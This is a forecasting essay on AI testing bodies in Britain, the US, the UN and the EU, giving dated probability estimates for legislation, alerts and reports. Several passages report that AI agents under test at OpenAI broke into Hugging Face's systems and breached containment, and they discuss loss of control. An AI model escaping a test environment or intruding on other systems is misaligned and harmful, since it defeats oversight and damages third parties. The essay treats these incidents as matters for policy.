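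CAISSI helped write the October 2026 guidance on AI incidents. It has also drafted advice on measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what a person could do without it, and NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. The centre has also assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had already released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, so the centre didn't need consent to assess the model and could not have stopped the release, whatever it found.

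The British institute's clearest influence on policy came through a letter dated 29 November 2026. In it, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed how uncertain this was. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee and announced four principles for AI: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and a focus on public benefit.

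The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is good evidence that the institute mattered, because Burnham named it as one source of his statement, though he also named AI companies and other leaders. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, pointed out that the committee's report had set out many of the same principles 12 days earlier. The letter does not count as adoption, because principles are not yet law or an order to anyone.

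Still, a body that no one was required to answer got a reply from the head of government within a day. The original task force reported directly to the prime minister, and the institute seems to have kept some of that access after moving into a department. A short reporting line should probably count for more in forecasts about policy than in forecasts about what companies do.

### New governments and new names

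Both bodies survived a change of governing party. Labour kept the British institute after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Burnham has since praised Sunak, a Conservative, for founding it.

The American changes went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact with the government on testing. The current name followed Trump's order of September 2026. The centre's tasks now include defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It could therefore oppose any British law that forced American companies to submit their models.

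Neither institute has a board whose seats can be left vacant, which may be why neither sat idle for years as the privacy board did. But a minister can change the mandate of a testing body inside a department with an announcement. A forecaster should expect such a body to exist after the next election and be much less sure that it will have the same job.

### The interruption of 2026

In September 2026 the British institute lost some of its access to new models. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which the company said only certain American organisations could use. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described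 this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

A senior American official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies". The stated aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

The White House dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, after work with the developers and the US government.

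Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, which is only 1.6% of the institute's life up to then. But the September models had been public for 20 days when the government announced that tests were under way, so the institute seems to have missed the chance to test them before release, which is part of its purpose. The share of major models it tests in time is therefore a better measure than the share of days on which it has access.

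Even that share can hide the main weakness of access by consent. Suppose companies submit 95% of ordinary models, but only 50% of the models with the most dangerous abilities, and that one model in ten is of the second kind:

(0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.905

The institute could then report testing about 90% of new models even though it missed half of those that most need testing. These figures are invented, but Mythos 5.1 fits the pattern. CNBC describes the Mythos line as Anthropic's most capable cybersecurity model, and the White House wanted first access because of how new models might affect the security of American systems.

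### Can staff replace legal powers?

The British institute's record suggests that money and skilled staff can achieve much of what legal powers would. It recruits strong technical people despite paying less than companies do, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri call them its most critical asset. Companies give it access to their models in exchange for expert testing. An institute with a legal right to access models but no staff able to test them would find very little.

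Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, makes a related argument from history in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalls that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, at first with only four inspectors. The example shows that laws need expert staff to enforce them, but it doesn't show that expert staff can do without legal powers, because the 1833 act also gave the inspectors the right to enter factories.

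The events of September are harder to explain if staff and money are enough. The British institute had a larger founding budget than its American counterpart and a strong reputation, yet American agencies went first because the companies were American. Testing skill could not have given the British institute more influence over those companies than the White House had.

It is less clear that a British legal right of access would have solved the problem. Companies would have faced a British law and a conflicting White House request, and could have avoided the conflict by releasing the models later in Britain or not at all. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites GovAI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation. The figures alone don't establish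 that cause, but they do show that companies are willing to hold models back from a market. A right of access would probably help more against a reluctant company than against a foreign government.

A company whose consent is needed for testing can also limit what evaluators publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If that is right, a forecaster should check whether a testing agreement lets the tester publish without the company's approval.

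For bodies that test technology, a multiplier of 1 for budget and staff is too low. On questions about finding and fixing flaws, a multiplier of about 1.5 for a large expert staff seems fair. It should not be much higher, since the American centre found serious flaws after starting with far less money. The multiplier should stay at 1 on questions about delaying a release or about access that a government opposes.

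### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

These forecasts also date from 5 December 2026.

| Question | Closing date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will a British law in force let a public body require developers to submit general-purpose AI models for testing? | 31 December 2027 | 34% |
| The same question, a year later | 31 December 2028 | 60% |
| Will a leading US developer release a major model without a British test beforehand because of a US government request? | 31 December 2027 | 40% |
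| Will a company say publicly that it delayed, restricted or cancelled a model's release because of a finding by either institute? | 31 December 2028 | 22% |

On 19 October 2026 the British government proposed something close to a right of access when it tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services. According to Smith, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Smith opposes the way the government introduced the clause and may be reading it broadly, but governments that propose such a power usually mean to pass it. Labour also holds seven of the 11 seats on the committee that asked for statutory access.

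The main obstacle is time. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that consultation and secondary legislation must follow. Suppose there is an 85% chance that Parliament passes a clause that still includes testing, and then a 40% chance that the detailed rules are in force by the end of 2027, rising to 70% a year later:

0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34

0.85 × 0.70 = 0.60

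A right to test models *before* release is less likely, perhaps 17% by the end of 2027. The clause covers developers because they supply services such as energy companies and data centres. An unreleased model has no such customers, so lawyers could argue about whether the developer's earlier models bring it under the law.

An equivalent American right has perhaps a 10% chance of becoming law by the end of 2028. The White House already gets much of what it wants by asking, so it has little need for a statute. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a self-regulatory body that the companies may set up under their accord with Trump, and this would give Congress a reason to wait. The new Democratic majority could pass a bill, but Trump will still be president at the end of 2028 and could veto it.

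**Another interruption.** The British institute had one known interruption in its first three years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next 13 months is about 30%. But the interruption came in 2026, when the White House had also begun to control access to models, so the rate may now be higher. A rate of one a year gives 66%. The midpoint is 48%, but the quick reversal in October and Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, which Burnham wants to use for a deal on AI, justify lowering it to 40%. Credible news reports of a request would count as well as a confirmed request, because companies often decline to comment.

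**A changed release.** More capable models should give the institutes more to object to. There might be a 55% chance that a finding by one of them delays, restricts or stops a release by the end of 2028. But the company may prefer to present the decision as its own, so the chance that it credits the institute in public might be 40%:

0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22

Fixing a flaw on schedule does not count, and neither does a restriction that a government requests without citing the institute, as with GPT-5.6. In September, British ministers were exploring a power to restrict dangerous AI systems, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). If Britain gains that power, companies would have more reason to act on a bad test result and would find it harder to hide why they acted.

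The first useful signal should be the government's reply to the business committee, probably by 18 January 2027, since British governments normally answer select committee reports within two months. If the government accepts the case for statutory access to models and gives a timetable, the 34% forecast might rise to 45%. If it praises voluntary cooperation and promises to keep the matter under review, a forecast of 20% would be more realistic.

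## Forecasting the UN and EU scientific panels on AI

The European Union, unlike Britain and the United States, has had the power to demand access to advanced models since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 scientists can formally alert the office that holds this power. A separate United Nations panel has 40 members and no power over anyone. In 2026 both panels took up the same incident, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems.

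### Two sets of terms

The UN panel's charter is a General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The EU panel has two founding texts. Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

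| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40, at most two of one nationality or affiliation | Up to 60, at least four-fifths from the European Economic Area |
| Who chooses them | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | The Commission, after an open call |
| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
| Pay | None mentioned | For tasks the AI Office requests |
| Secretariat | UN staff, within existing resources | AI Office and the Commission's research centre |
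| Budget | No figure; voluntary donations | No figure |
| Information rights | None | Can ask the AI Office to obtain company documents |
| Reporting duty | One summary report a year; up to two updates a year to the Assembly | No regular report; opinions and alerts as needed |
| Who must respond | Nobody | AI Office must handle an alert within two weeks |

The UN panel's annual report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and can only assess existing research. The panel therefore shares a weakness with the financial crisis inquiry, whose charter required findings but not recommendations. The panel's founding resolution also excludes military AI.

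The EU panel has the stricter rule on conflicts of interest. Its members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, while UN members only have to disclose such interests.

The UN filled its panel faster than the European Commission did. It chose its 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, gives 12 February 2026 as the start of their term, less than six months after the resolution. The Commission made its appointments on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), almost 15 months after its regulation. The delay probably did little harm, because the AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until August.

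### How an EU alert works

The EU panel's main formal power is the "qualified alert", which involves four steps.

1. The panel must have reason to suspect one of two things, under the European Commission's *Article 90*. Either a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities in those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.
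2. If members need evidence from a company for one of their tasks, the member leading that task, called the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to obtain it. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, must agree. The office has two weeks to decide, and it must give reasons if it refuses.
3. A majority of the members, at least 31, must approve the alert, which has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons.
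4. The AI Office has two weeks to open measures against the company or close the alert. Before it opens any, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The Commission's powers range from mild to severe. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can request documents and information. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate the model, with access that may extend to source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. *Article 93* lets it ask a company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold talks with the company, and the Commission can make any promises from those talks binding. A company that refuses a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

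The panel depends on the AI Office throughout this procedure, much as the American privacy board depends on the attorney general for subpoenas. Only the rapporteur and two other members may see confidential documents that the office obtains, so most of the 31 members who approve an alert might have to vote on evidence they cannot read. The Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so they earn nothing for an alert they prepare on their own initiative.

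The two-week limit is weaker than it looks because it runs only from the receipt of a complete alert, and the office can pause it by asking for more information. Under the European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, alerts are expected to "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The regulation does not require the office to explain why it closed an alert. American accident investigators can rely on a stronger duty to reply, which requires reasons for a refusal.

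### What the panels had done by December 2026

The UN panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 139 days after its members' term began. It covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned that it may be too late to act on a risk by the time the evidence about it is clear.

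All 40 members of the UN panel had to agree on the report's text, which tends to remove the most contested claims. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, told the General Assembly in June that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings, because an April retreat in Madrid had done much to get the report finished on time. The panel's budget clause is weak if it has to ask for travel money four months into its term, but the panel still met its first deadline.

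In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and that governments will carry this omission into their policies. Salvaggio also says that the panel adapted its definition from earlier wording in the AI Act and from the OECD. This shows that definitions can spread, but it is not evidence that the panel influences laws, because here the wording passed from a law to the panel.

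The panel published its second product, a brief on the Hugging Face incident, on 21 September, about two months after the break-in. That was quick for a UN body, though the panel had no legal power to demand OpenAI's records. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's more immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and it did not predict a severe loss of control.

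The EU panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October, 18 days after the UN brief. The same day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the EU's existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The panel then contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. That 25 November account mentions no formal alert and doesn't include the companies' answers.

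Within six months of its appointment, the EU panel had influenced what a regulator asked two companies, without using its main power, which is to issue alerts. A forecaster who counted only alerts would miss this. One who compared the panels' publications would conclude that the UN panel was more active, although the EU panel was the one that got questions to the companies.

The panels are not fully independent cases, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and appears on the European Commission's list of EU panel members. A view that both panels express may partly reflect his influence.

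It is unclear how far the AI Office can take its inquiry. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the incidents had raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarised a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release and that the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement fell short of what he wanted.

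In November, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders asking that the Commission follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the letter also asked the EU to check companies' claims, such as those about computing use, because the strictest rules depend on what companies declare about themselves.

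### The international calls of late 2026

On 22 September, the day after the UN panel's brief, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for tighter control of advanced AI. They wanted mandatory testing before release, with enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI abilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

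The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The American position matters most for testing, because the main companies involved in that summer's incidents are American.

The brief probably did not cause the call, since 21 governments would have needed more than a day to agree on a text. Both were responses to the same incidents. The panel's July report may have helped persuade some signatories, but nothing in Stanciuc's account connects the report to the call.

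On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the deadline. The EU is also pushing for an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. It hopes the American midterm results will help, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI.

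### The climate panel as a precedent

The obvious reference class for the UN panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Its first assessment came out in 1990. In May 1992, less than four years after the panel's founding, governments adopted the UN climate convention, which names the panel as a source of scientific advice. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels can spur collective action if they balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility, and that they decline if they do not. He uses climate and biodiversity as examples.

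Forecasters should be careful with the climate panel as a precedent, because people remember it for its success. Its early mandate was also stronger than the AI panel's. In December 1988 the General Assembly asked for recommendations through the climate panel, including elements for a possible climate treaty, while the AI panel's resolution rules out prescriptions.

Governments are also more committed to the climate panel's conclusions, because they are its members and approve the summary of each major report line by line. This process is slow, but it makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The AI panel's members serve as individuals, and governments do not approve their text, so the panel can publish sooner but ministers can ignore it more easily.

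The AI panel's evidence also depends more on what companies disclose, whereas much of the data on the climate comes from public weather services, satellites and universities.

The comparison is weakest on speed. The climate panel now takes six to eight years over a full round of assessments. The AI panel reports every year, but even that may be too slow. Its July report found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If that continued for the 12 months between two reports, complexity would grow by a factor of between:

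2^(12/7) = 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

The short briefs are the panel's best answer to this problem, and the resolution lets the panel issue as many as it thinks necessary.

### Other EU bodies that can warn

The closest precedent for the EU panel is the European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU created in December 2010 to watch for dangers to the financial system. The board can issue formal warnings and recommendations. It made its first recommendation within a year, but it did not publish warnings to individual countries until November 2016, when it warned eight of them about risks in their housing markets.

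If a first published warning takes about six years on average, the chance of one in any 13-month period is about 17%. That rate comes from a single case, the financial board, and some differences between the two bodies make a warning from the AI panel more likely while others make it less likely. The financial board consists mostly of central bankers and supervisors, who know that a public warning can frighten markets, whereas most of the AI panel's members are academics with less reason to be discreet. The risks the panel watches also change much faster than house prices. But the panel can take its concerns directly to an office that is looking into the incidents, so a formal alert would often add little.

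The European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, shows that experts will use a right to give advice without being asked. It can choose its own subjects, and it issued advice on AI in November 2026, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. But an ethics opinion is much easier to issue than an alert, because it does not start a legal procedure against a named company.

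### Seven dated questions

These forecasts use information available on 5 December 2026.

| Question | Closing date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will the Commission or the EU panel confirm that the panel has issued a qualified alert? | 31 December 2027 | 29% |
| If so, will the AI Office open measures instead of closing the alert? | Three months after the alert | 80% |
| Will the Commission formally ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93? | 31 December 2028 | 4% |
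| Will the UN panel publish its first full annual report? | 31 July 2027 | 88% |
| Will a treaty, national law or EU legal act cite a report by the UN panel? | 31 December 2028 | 36% |
| Will the General Assembly adopt a framework for AI risks that includes independent oversight? | 23 November 2027 | 6% |
| Will the General Assembly have appointed UN panel members for a second term? | 11 February 2029 | 70% |

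**A first alert.** The financial board's record gives a starting point of 17%. The incidents of 2026 seem serious enough to justify the procedure's multiplier of 3 for a new disaster:

0.17/0.83 × 3 = 0.61, which is a probability of 0.38

The Commission might keep an alert confidential, since the regulation does not specifically require it to publish one. If the chance that the public learns of an alert is 75%, the forecast is 0.38 × 0.75 = 0.29. The first alert may well concern a model's classification rather than an accident. Members could base such an alert largely on estimates of computing power, without having to settle whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

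Once the panel issues an alert, the AI Office would find it awkward to ignore a majority of experts whom the Commission chose, and even a request for documents would count as a measure. The main reason not to put the probability of a measure above 80% is that the office might say an existing inquiry already covers the subject.

**A restriction or recall.** The Commission has perhaps a 25% chance of completing an evaluation that raises serious concern about a company's model by the end of 2028. If it does, talks would probably produce promises from the company, so the chance of a formal request to restrict or remove the model might be 15%, or about 4% overall. EU leaders are also wary of the economic and geopolitical consequences of acting alone, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises.

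The resolution calls for the UN panel to present its annual report at a meeting in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum that usually takes place in May. The panel met a tighter deadline in 2026, so the main risks to the 2027 report are funding and disagreement among the panel's members.

A citation in binding rules is more likely than it sounds, because EU legal acts often cite scientific reports in their preambles. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an EU act cites the panel by the end of 2028, and a 15% chance that a treaty or a national law does. If the two are independent:

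1 − (0.75 × 0.85) = 0.36

Such a citation would be weak evidence of influence, since lawmakers can add one to support a decision they have already made. There is perhaps a 3% chance that a binding rule gives the panel's findings legal effect, for example by using them to set a testing threshold.

The General Assembly agreed in September 2024 to create the UN's scientific panel on AI and an annual discussion forum, then took 11 months to settle their terms, even though neither can bind anyone. A global framework with independent oversight would be much harder to negotiate. The Assembly has a 25% chance of adopting any framework by Guterres's deadline, and such a framework has a 25% chance of including independent oversight, so the chance of both is about 6%. A smaller group of countries could create a body sooner, but without the United States it would struggle to inspect the leading companies'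 unreleased models.

Under the resolution, the Assembly "may" consider a second term for the panel during a session that starts in September 2027, but it doesn't have to. A majority could renew the panel over American objections, and the UN seldom closes a body that most of its members like. But the first appointments came more than five months after the resolution, and a similar delay could leave the panel without members in February 2029 even if most governments wanted to keep it.
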